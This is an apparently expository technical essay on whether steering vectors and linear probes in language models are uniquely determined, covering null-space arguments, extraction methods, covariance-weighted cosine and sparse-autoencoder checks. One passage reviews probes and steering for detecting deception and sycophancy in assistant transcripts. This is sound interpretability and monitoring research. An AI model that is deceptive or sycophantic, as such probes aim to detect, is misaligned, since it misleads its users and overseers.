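To look for a shared null direction, one can average the squared effect of w over prompts. On one prompt, this effect is the squared length of Jw, or wᵀJᵀJw, so the average is wᵀMw, where M is the average of JᵀJ. Squares are never negative, so the average is zero only if w has no effect on any of the prompts. Averaging J itself would not work because effects of opposite sign can cancel. If w raises a token's score by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, its average effect is zero even though it changes both outputs.

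Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimate the effective rank of M, a count of directions that gives less weight to those with smaller effects. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they get about 1,990 out of 2,304 on general text. If that is right, weak directions make up only about a seventh of the space. The estimate is indirect, because they counted how many features in sparse autoencoders of increasing size noticeably influence the output, then fitted a curve to four of the counts. The 95 per cent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the 2,304 directions available. They treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

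Other measurements suggest a large set of weak directions. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle layers, the ratio between the most and the least amplified direction is typically between 100 and 1,000. This ratio is finite, so these layers shrink some directions relative to others without erasing any. The shrinking compounds across layers, and the effective rank, out of a possible 4,096, is about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers multiplied together. An effective rank of 6.7 means that about seven directions account for most of the amplification, though the others may still have an effect. They gave each layer a single token at a time, which leaves out the influence of one token on another, and kept at most 512 directions when multiplying the layers.

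The two results could both be right if the model's output on each prompt is sensitive to only a few directions, which differ between prompts. A steering vector would then have many equivalents on any one prompt but few or none across all prompts. This is a guess, since the studies used different models and different ways of averaging, but there is some evidence that sensitivity varies with context. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, from the middle layer to the last, on texts including news, recipes, code and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The most sensitive directions differed between contexts, and the average Jacobian was unlike the individual ones.

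This makes it risky to infer a null space from an average. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) use an averaged Jacobian to divide the 2,304 directions of Gemma-2-2B into 1,536 "live" and 768 "quiet" ones. They warn that the quiet directions are not necessarily an exact null space and may matter in some contexts. Many directions probably have weak effects on most prompts, but none of these studies found one that has no effect on any prompt.

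### Large steering strengths

The argument also relies on small pushes, whereas researchers often steer with large ones. Take a model with a single output,

F(h) = h₁ + h₂h₃,

and an activation h = (1, 0, 0). At this point, a small change in the second or third number alone has no effect, so w = (0, 0, 1) is in the null space. Let v = (1, 1, 0).

| Strength α | Output with v | Output with v + w |
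|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |

The outputs differ by α², which is negligible at α = 0.1 but not at α = 2. Steering with v changes the second number, and the third number affects the output once the second is nonzero. In general, adding w leaves the output unchanged only if w is in the null space at every activation the steering reaches. The constant direction in GPT-2 meets this condition. For other directions, Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that the linear approximation is valid only near the original activation, and rely on experiments for larger strengths.

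### The behavioural tests

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tests Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The shorter version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humour, while a longer version covers five traits, including truthfulness.

For each trait, the researchers added a random vector at right angles to v. The model then wrote 10 answers to each of 100 new prompts with v, and another 10 with the altered vector. A formula scored each answer from 0 to 1 using word lists and features such as sentence length. The researchers compared the two sets of answers using Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The table shows the results for three traits, with 10 random vectors each. The last column compares the score from the random vector alone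 with the score from v.

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d | Correlation of scores | Random vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The differences are negligible, but a simpler explanation than a null space is that the original and altered vectors were almost identical. The altered vector is the sum of v and a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is the squared length of v plus 1. The procedure also required the altered vector to be about as long as v, which is possible only if v is much longer than 1. The paper does not report the length of v, but if it is 10, the cosine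 similarity between the two vectors is 10/√101, or about 0.995. Even if the altered vector is 1 per cent longer than v, the cosine similarity is 0.99.

The last column probably shows that neither vector changed the score much. The paper's abstract interprets it as orthogonal perturbations achieving 95 to 100 per cent of the original steering efficacy, but that would mean a random vector of length 1 makes text as formal, polite and funny as a vector built for the purpose, which is far less likely. If neither vector had much effect, the score with no steering would be about the same. The paper does not report those scores, so readers cannot tell from the table whether v steered the model at all.

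Another test steered for formality at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The average scores with the original and altered vectors stayed within 0.023 of each other. This test has the same weakness, since two vectors should produce similar scores at every strength if they are nearly identical or if neither has any effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also expected equivalent vectors to give highly correlated scores. The correlations are at most 0.41, and for humour they are close to zero. Random variation between answers could explain the low correlations, but the result does not meet their criterion.

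Judging equivalence by a single score can also make almost any steering vector look arbitrary. Suppose the score depends smoothly on the activation, and let g be the score's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. To first order, adding w changes the score by g·w, so any w perpendicular to g leaves it unchanged. In a 2,048-dimensional space, these vectors form a 2,047-dimensional subspace, whatever the rest of the model is like. Venkatesh and Kurapath call their test conservative because, as they correctly note, vectors with different scores must produce different outputs, but vectors with the same score can also produce different outputs.

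A random vector also doesn't test the theorem directly, because only 20 to 25 per cent of its squared length would lie in the null space, by the paper's rough estimate. The paper suggests that the rest produces scattered changes that don't add up to a change in the trait. This is plausible and would explain why random directions make poor steering vectors, but it is a different explanation from the one in the proof.

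### Logits and the size of the null space

The longer version of the paper includes a more demanding test, which compares logits instead of scores and uses a random vector of the same length as v. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 113.06, the random vector moved them by 118.24, and the two together moved them by 165.91. Venkatesh and Kurapath report a ratio of 0.71, which is the shift from the random vector divided by the combined shift.

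High-dimensional geometry predicts this ratio. If two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, their sum is √2 times as long as either, so the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.707. A perturbation in the null space would have given a ratio of 0. Here the random vector changed the logits slightly more than steering did, so v and the altered vector were not equivalent in their full outputs. They may still have been equivalent in truthfulness, because a large change in the logits can consist of changes in wording unrelated to the trait.

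Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space by recording activations for 200 prompts, computing the covariance matrix, and counting the directions in which the activations varied appreciably. They found 57 such directions in one model and 139 in the other, and concluded that 94 per cent of the first model's space and 86 per cent of the second's was null. But 200 points cannot vary in more than 199 independent directions, so with 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions this method would find a null space of more than 90 per cent in any model, even one whose output depended on every direction.

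The percentages also contain an arithmetic error. They match 1 − 57/1000 and 1 − 139/1000, but the activations have 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, not 1,000. Using either correct denominator gives fractions between 93 and 99 per cent. This makes the null space look larger, but the estimate would still mostly reflect the number of prompts.

Even with a larger sample, covariance would measure how much activations vary, not how much that variation affects the output. In the four toy activations, the second number is always 1, so the covariance matrix puts it in the null space, yet the output depends on it. The third number varies a good deal but has no effect. Ostrow and colleagues prove with a two-dimensional counterexample that an influential direction can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown the two null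 spaces to be the same. Covariance may still be a rough guide in practice, since in Ostrow and colleagues' four models the directions with the most variance had more influence than random ones.

The experiments therefore give little evidence of how many vectors are equivalent to a given one. But the proof shows that if a direction in a model has no effect across prompts and strengths, behavioural tests cannot determine how much of it belongs in a steering vector. Similarly, if a vector w has only a weak effect on every prompt and isn't too long, a test of limited precision cannot distinguish a steering vector v from v + w. How much v can vary without the test detecting it depends on the model, the layer, the prompts and the test's precision.

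### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 vectors at right angles to one another, each of which made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, write code. The model's activations have 2,048 numbers. He began with a vector that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. An automatic search had found this vector by looking for vectors of length 7 with a large effect on later layers.

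He then trained a second vector by gradient descent to bring the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, as close as possible to those that the original vector produced. After every step, he removed any part of the new vector that lay along the original. He repeated this many times, keeping each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones. The method produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages. About the first 700 also gave next-token probabilities very close to those under the original vector.

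The new vectors had lengths near 20, almost three times that of the original. Shortening some of them to 7 made the model stop writing code and give its usual kind of answer. The average of the first 20 vectors didn't work either, but it was also much shorter. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors. Multiplying the averages by √n to restore the length made the model write code again, which suggests that the vectors' effects can be combined.

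It is tempting to suppose that there is one true code direction and that the 800 vectors all point roughly along it. Bessel's inequality rules this out. Let d be the true direction, with length 1, and let u₁, …, uₘ be orthogonal vectors of length 1. One can write d as the sum of its parts along the u's plus a remainder r at right angles to all of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

1 = (u₁·d)² + … + (uₘ·d)² + |r|²,

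so the squared cosine similarities between d and the u's add up to at most 1. If each cosine similarity is at least 0.3, each square is at least 0.09, and there can be at most 11 such vectors, because 12 × 0.09 is 1.08. The number of dimensions makes no difference. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine similarity can be at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.035.

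A very small shared component might still be enough. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.035 with d pushes the activation by 0.7 along d at length 20, but by only 0.25 at length 7. If the model starts writing code at around 0.7, this would explain why the long vectors worked and the shortened ones failed, and it also fits the results for the rescaled averages. This explanation could be tested by adding up 100 of the vectors. Their unwanted parts would partly cancel, so the sum should have a cosine similarity of 0.35 with d and should work when scaled to a length of only 2. The researcher rescaled his averages to about the length of the individual vectors, so his results don't show whether this is true.

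This account does not explain why the rest of each vector, which is nearly all of it, has so little effect. Later layers may merge different inputs. The search only required a match at layer 16, eight layers after the intervention. If those eight layers map many different activations to nearly the same state, gradient descent will find such activations. The difference between a new vector and the original then corresponds to w in the null-space argument, except that it is about 21 units long instead of very small. Fernando and Guitchounts' finding that successive layers squeeze most directions makes this explanation more plausible, although they studied another model.

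The vectors may instead push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, as their unusual length and their failure when shortened suggest. However, the search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors may exist. The vectors also worked on several kinds of prompt, which would be surprising if they exploited a quirk of one input.

The researcher also considered that a model might represent something as common as code redundantly, in several separate directions, so that it can use whichever combines most easily with other features. This could explain a handful of vectors, but he doubted that a model would need 800. One could check by measuring whether the vectors are strongly present in the model's activations when it writes code without steering. If they are not, the model can respond to these directions without using them to represent code.

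The best explanation seems to be that the vectors share a small component and their effects merge in later layers, because this accounts for the lengths, the failures and the averages with the fewest assumptions. On this view, the 800 vectors are many ways of triggering one behaviour rather than 800 representations of it. Researchers have also reported more than one direction that affects whether chat models refuse requests, so multiple effective vectors are not limited to code.

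### When one vector behaves differently on different prompts

The same vector can also have different effects on different prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. Like most work on steering, it assumes that concepts correspond to fixed directions, but it doesn't assume that these directions are at right angles to each other. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

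For a given prompt, Gao and colleagues subtract the original activation from one that expresses the target concept. The difference is the axis of the cylinder, and moving along it is the ideal way to steer that prompt. It is a sum of contributions from many concepts. Each may point partly sideways, but the sideways parts cancel because the sum lies on the axis. A steering vector computed from other prompts will usually be somewhat off the axis, and its sideways part can promote the target concept or its competitors. Gao and colleagues summarise the main sideways directions with a plane at right angles to the axis. Its "sensitive sectors" are the regions where a sideways push promotes the target concept.

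They argue that one can estimate how large the sideways part is, but not which sector it falls in. The sector is also unidentifiable because different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference. Suppose a two-dimensional space has three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could consist of one unit each of the first two concepts, or of 1.41 units of the third. The axis is the same in both cases, but the sideways push that would help the target concept may differ.

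Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In one experiment, they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector for each prompt. The more they removed, the higher the strength needed for the target concept to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. In another, they compared pairs of prompts for the same concept to see whether prompts with similar axes needed similar strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

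These results are good evidence that the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the ideal direction can matter. They are compatible with the negligible effects in Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests, where the perpendicular part was random and short, because here it comes from contrasts between real activations and can be much larger. The evidence for the cylinder itself is weaker. The hypothesis predicts a correlation near zero, but the correlation would also be near zero if the strength at which a concept first appears were a noisy measure, or if it depended on some feature of the prompt unrelated to sectors. Gao and colleagues also mapped the cylinder for individual prompts by optimising steering vectors of different lengths and finding the main directions in which they varied. However, they started every optimisation from a multiple of the difference vector, so the procedure favours a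 long axis near that vector.

Two steering vectors can have the same average success rate but work on different prompts. Suppose one vector makes a model honest on half of a set of prompts, and another does so on the other half. Both succeed 50 per cent of the time, so a researcher who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a steering vector may therefore come from averaging over prompts, and more detailed behavioural evidence, such as a prompt-by-prompt comparison, could remove it. Even with that evidence, vectors that differ only within a null space shared by every prompt would remain indistinguishable.

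## Do different extraction methods find the same direction?

Researchers find an honesty direction by applying a formula to labelled activations, rather than by searching through all the vectors that would change a model's behaviour. Different formulas can give very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, and used the mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression to predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. All three standard methods predicted well above chance, but their directions had little in common. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.02 between the mean difference and the discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the discriminant and logistic regression. For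 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.01.

If two questionnaires for the same trait agreed this poorly, a psychologist would doubt that they measured the same thing. This comparison is fair only if the extraction methods estimate the same quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Disagreement between methods that share an estimand is a sign of noise or a false assumption, but methods with different estimands can disagree however much data there is, and both can be right.

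### What each method optimises

Let δ be the mean difference. If the probe is a direction w, the average scores of the two groups differ by w·δ. Among directions of length 1, this gap is largest when w points along δ. The mean difference is therefore optimal if only the averages matter, but it does not account for how widely the scores vary within each group.

Linear discriminant analysis, the method behind the Fisher discriminant, does take account of it. Let Σ be the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies within a group and how much each pair varies together. The scores then have a within-group variance of wᵀΣw, and the method maximises

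(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

A change of coordinates gives the answer. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and let u = Σ^½w and q = Σ^(−½)δ. Then w·δ = u·q and wᵀΣw = u·u, so the ratio becomes (u·q)² / (u·u). This is the squared length of q times the squared cosine similarity between u and q, and it is largest when u points along q. So Σ^½w is proportional to Σ^(−½)δ, and multiplying both by Σ^(−½) gives

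w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

In the new coordinates, each group spreads out equally in every direction, so the difference between the group means separates them best. Converting that direction back to the original coordinates introduces the inverse covariance.

Activations have thousands of dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so researchers add a constant λ to its diagonal. As λ grows, the resulting direction approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker built their continuous range of directions by varying λ.

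Logistic regression sets the probability that an activation is honest to 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, it also estimates Σ⁻¹δ. Many directions usually separate a small training set perfectly, and a penalty on large weights then determines which one the method returns. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest members of the two groups. That direction can depend on a few borderline examples.

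Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the paired differences vary most, whether or not that variation has anything to do with the trait. It can therefore miss a small shift that all the pairs share and pick out a larger one whose sign varies from pair to pair. Suppose four pairs have the differences (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0). *Representation Engineering* flipped the sign of every other difference, which here gives (1, 3), (−1, −3), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). These vary most in the second number, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at a right angle to the mean difference.

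### Two directions from the same data

When neuroscientists tried to read brain activity from many sensors at once, they found that the mean difference and the discriminant can differ. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors and two experimental conditions. The first sensor averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, and the second averages 0 in both, so the mean difference δ is (3, 0). Within each condition, the sensors have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30.

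To invert a two-by-two covariance matrix, one swaps the variances, reverses the sign of the covariance and divides by the determinant, here 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. This gives

Σ⁻¹δ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3),

which has the direction (1, 2). The best classifier thus gives twice as much weight to the second sensor, although its average is the same in both conditions. The reason is that noise tends to push the two sensors in opposite directions, so adding twice the second reading to the first cancels some of the noise.

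| Direction | Gap between averages | Spread within each group | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), mean difference | 3 | 1.01 | 2.97 |
| (1, 2), discriminant | 3 | 0.65 | 4.63 |

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.45, which is an angle of 63 degrees. With other covariances the angle can come as close to 90 degrees as one likes, but it never reaches 90 because the dot product of δ and Σ⁻¹δ is always positive. Neither direction is arbitrary, since (1, 0) is the direction in which the readings differ on average and (1, 2) gives the weighted sum that best tells the conditions apart.

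### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues call (1, 0) a pattern and (1, 2) a filter. A pattern describes how a signal shows up in the measurements, while a filter describes how to combine the measurements to recover the signal, including how to cancel interference. A surgeon who confused the two and read large classifier weights as a map of some brain function could cut in the wrong place, because the largest weight may belong to a sensor that doesn't pick up that function at all.

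Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it into a pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, 2) is (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30), or (0.42, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean difference. A probe and a covariance matrix are therefore enough to recover both the filter and the pattern.

Filters and patterns also respond differently to a change of units. Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1), and someone multiplies the second coordinate of every activation by ten. The steering vector becomes (1, 10), but the probe must become (1, 0.1) to give the same scores. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.20, although the model has not changed. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues more abstractly that a probe belongs to the dual space, the space of functions that turn activations into scores, and that adding it to an activation is valid only if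 the geometry is Euclidean. The paper proposes "dual steering", which adds the probe in the dual space instead, and shows that this disturbs other concepts as little as possible.

The pattern can steer better than the filter because pushes of equal length are not equally disruptive. The second number in the example has a standard deviation of only 0.39, so a push of 1 along it takes the activation far outside its normal range. For a fixed length, the push v that most changes a behaviour points along the behaviour's gradient g, which is the filter if the later layers read the trait as well as possible. If we instead limit how unusual the push may be, as measured by vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the best choice is v = Σg. When g is the filter, Σg is the pattern, which is the mean difference.

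So the case for steering with the mean difference assumes that later layers decode the trait almost optimally and that unusual changes to the activations cause the most side effects. Both assumptions may hold for some traits and layers but not others, and the experimental results are mixed.

### Reading and steering in real models

In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect when both disturbed unrelated text equally. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes.

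For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But the directions came from one kind of text and were tested on another. When the texts matched, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, so some of the apparent difference between extraction methods came from the data.

They also tested whether directions carry over between models. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral text, without truth or sentiment labels. Steering vectors go forward through this map, while probes go through the transpose of the reverse map, for the same reason that the two respond differently to a change of units. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean-difference steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering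 effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. This contrast is partly an artefact, because losses look small when scores are near AUROC's maximum of 1. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent. Still, if a direction were merely an accident of one model's training, we would not expect it to work in another model after a map fitted on unrelated text.

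Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They applied both the mean difference and logistic regression to the last token of a reply and to an average over its tokens, and they also tried logistic regression with a learned weighting of the tokens. They then used three of the five probes to steer the model while it processed a transcript, and asked it whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive, or sycophantic. An effect of 1 means that steering changed the model's answer as much as swapping in a transcript that really showed the behaviour.

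| Behaviour | Method | AUROC on similar data | AUROC on a new kind of data | Steering effect on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Mean difference, averaged tokens | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.53 |
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Deception | Logistic regression, weighted tokens | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference, averaged tokens | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
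| Sycophancy | Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression, weighted tokens | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

All three probes score perfectly on deception data like the training set, so those data give no reason to prefer one of them. But their steering effects differ by more than a factor of ten. On another set of deception scenarios, where all the effects were small, steering with the mean difference and with logistic regression moved the verdict in opposite directions.

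The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of logistic regression. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 closes the gap between the two groups' averages. For any direction other than the mean difference δ, this can only mean closing the gap along that direction, so the vector's length is the length of δ times the cosine similarity between the two. If the cosine similarity is 0.3, the logistic regression vector is less than a third as long as δ. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal disturbance is fairer, and it shows a smaller difference between the methods.

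For sycophancy, the order changes. The best detector on new data was a mean difference computed at the last token (AUROC 0.88), but the best steering vector came from logistic regression with weighted tokens. In these data, honest and sycophantic replies differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over tokens dilutes the signal. Averaging over a whole reply and using only its last token estimate different quantities, even with the same formula. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with the last-token mean difference, so the reversal may be due to the choice of tokens rather than of estimator.

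Steering can also affect the model's verdict on a transcript and its own writing differently. In most tests, steering hardly changed the grades that a second model gave the steered model's replies. One exception was the mean difference for sycophancy at a strength of 1, which raised the grade from about 1 to above 9 out of 10. At that setting, the verdict moved the wrong way and the text lost much of its coherence.

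The gap is widest in the study of conflicting instructions, where Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered on four kinds of conflict, such as whether to answer in JSON (a structured data format) or plain prose. The unsteered model followed the developer in 13 per cent of coherent replies. The discriminant separated the two outcomes best, but steering with it raised the figure only to 16 per cent. Steering with the average of four logistic regression probes, one trained for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53 per cent. At a strength where the average reached 40 per cent, the individual probes reached only 11 to 26 per cent.

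The successful vector was an average of filters, which doesn't fit a simple rule that patterns work for steering and filters for reading. Averaging probably helped by keeping what the four filters had in common and cancelling some of what was specific to each. The researchers didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so we don't know how it would have compared. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together had a high cosine similarity to the average but steered less well, so high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee the same steering effect.

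The low cosine similarities between their three methods have more than one explanation. The mean difference and the discriminant estimate different directions, so their similarity of 0.02 is not alarming in itself. The mean difference may also partly reflect the type of conflict rather than the outcome, because developers win some types far more often than others and the two groups therefore contain different mixes. Its best accuracy was 0.81, while a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 0.80. But the discriminant and logistic regression estimate the same direction if the groups are Gaussian with equal covariance. Their similarity of 0.30 therefore reflects noise, the different penalties or a failure of that assumption, unless ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare two probes.

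### Comparing probes by their scores

Suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.0001, and they are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank activations in nearly the same order, even though their cosine similarity is −0.92. This is because the second number varies too little to have much effect on either probe's ranking.

The covariance-weighted cosine, also known as the Mahalanobis cosine, corrects for this:

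cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)).

Here Σ is the overall covariance of the data used to compare the probes. Since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores u·h and v·h, the whole expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is 0.995 in the example.

For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) took activations from Llama-3.3-70B. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, but together they vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so two probes can differ in thousands of directions with little effect on their output. The researchers trained a probe on each of several kinds of true and false statements and lies, tested it on all the others, and compared it with a probe trained on the test domain itself. In a linear fit, the weighted cosine between the two probes accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the transferred probe's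 AUROC (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56 per cent.

A follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other models, layers and subjects.

| Model and subject | R², weighted cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
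| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender of author or subject | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The follow-up also explains why the relationship between AUROC and the weighted cosine is so close. Let s be the gap between the two groups' average scores on the new data, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the scores are Gaussian and the groups are equally large, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the reference probe separates the groups very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, and the weighted cosine is 0, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83. Both level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

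This makes an R² of 0.98 less surprising. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. When the reference probe is almost perfect, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so the weighted cosine measures how well the old probe predicts the labels, which AUROC also measures on another scale. Forecasting the old probe's performance this way saves no work, because training the reference probe requires labelled data from the new domain, and one could test the old probe directly on those data. The more useful result is that a low ordinary cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that they detect different things. This applies to the 0.30 between the discriminant and logistic regression.

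The weighted cosine also has limits. When Ying and colleagues used a mean difference as the reference instead of logistic regression, R² fell to 0.79, as their theory predicts for a reference that is not close to the best filter. They suggest that researchers might also compare steering vectors this way, but the argument is weaker for steering vectors. Probes that differ only along directions in which activations never vary are interchangeable, but steering vectors that differ this way may not be, because steering can move activations along those directions and change the output. For steering vectors, it would make more sense to weight each direction by its effect on later layers, using the average of JᵀJ from the null-space argument in place of Σ.

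### Agreement between samples and prompts

Psychologists check the reliability of a test by splitting its questions into two halves and correlating the scores. A mean difference allows the same check, since one can compute it from separate halves of the prompt pairs. Rescale the difference for each pair to length 1, and let r be the average cosine similarity between the differences for two pairs. The average of n differences has a squared length of about (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and two such averages from separate sets of pairs have a product of about r. Their cosine similarity is therefore about

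nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test will become if they add questions. It shows that a steering vector can be very stable even if the pairs behind it hardly agree. With r = 0.05, two vectors from 50 pairs each have a cosine similarity of 0.72, which rises to 0.96 with 500 pairs each. The extra pairs make the average easier to reproduce but no better at describing any one pair, whose difference still has a cosine similarity of only about 0.23 with the average.

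Agreement among the pairs is the more informative measure. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was reliable for some behaviours, but for others it had little effect or the opposite of the intended effect on many questions. It was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when activations for answers that matched the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector from activations for answers that didn't.

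Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The geometry fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Each pair's difference includes a contribution from the answer letters, whose sign depends on which letter matches the behaviour. If the behaviour itself has only a small effect on the activations, the letters will account for most of each difference, and the differences will point in different directions even if the behaviour's effect is perfectly linear.

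Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet they performed about equally well overall, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. This would happen if each vector consisted of a shared part that affects the behaviour and a part that comes from the prompt format. If so, the format is another choice in defining the estimand, and it affects the direction more than the result. The shared difficulty also suggests that the unreliability comes mostly from the behaviour and the model, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to fix it.

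### Matching steering vectors to sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders find directions without contrasting prompts, so their features can be used to check steering vectors. If a steering vector represents a concept, the features it breaks down into should include the one for that concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed by formula did line up with some features, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax.

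Such a result could mean that the vectors do not represent their concepts, or it could come from the autoencoder's dictionary of features. An autoencoder trained to give sparse descriptions may learn "red square" and "red circle" as separate features and have none for "red". A vector for red would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two, if they are at right angles. If the dictionary splits a broad concept such as honesty evenly into 400 narrow features, the similarity with each is 0.05, and a modest formatting component will have a higher similarity than any of them. Most sparse autoencoders also cannot represent negative amounts of a feature, which a steering vector can contain because it is a difference between activations.

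These explanations are less convincing for the vectors that steered best. Shukla found that vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts. Gradient descent selects vectors by their effect on the output, so it may find one of many that trigger a behaviour, as with the 800 vectors for writing code. Training several vectors for the same concept from different starting points would test this. If they steered equally well but had little in common, even in their effects on later layers, the choice among them would be arbitrary. If they converged, the model would have a definite direction for producing the behaviour, and the dictionary would lack a feature for it.

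## Is there one honesty direction or several?

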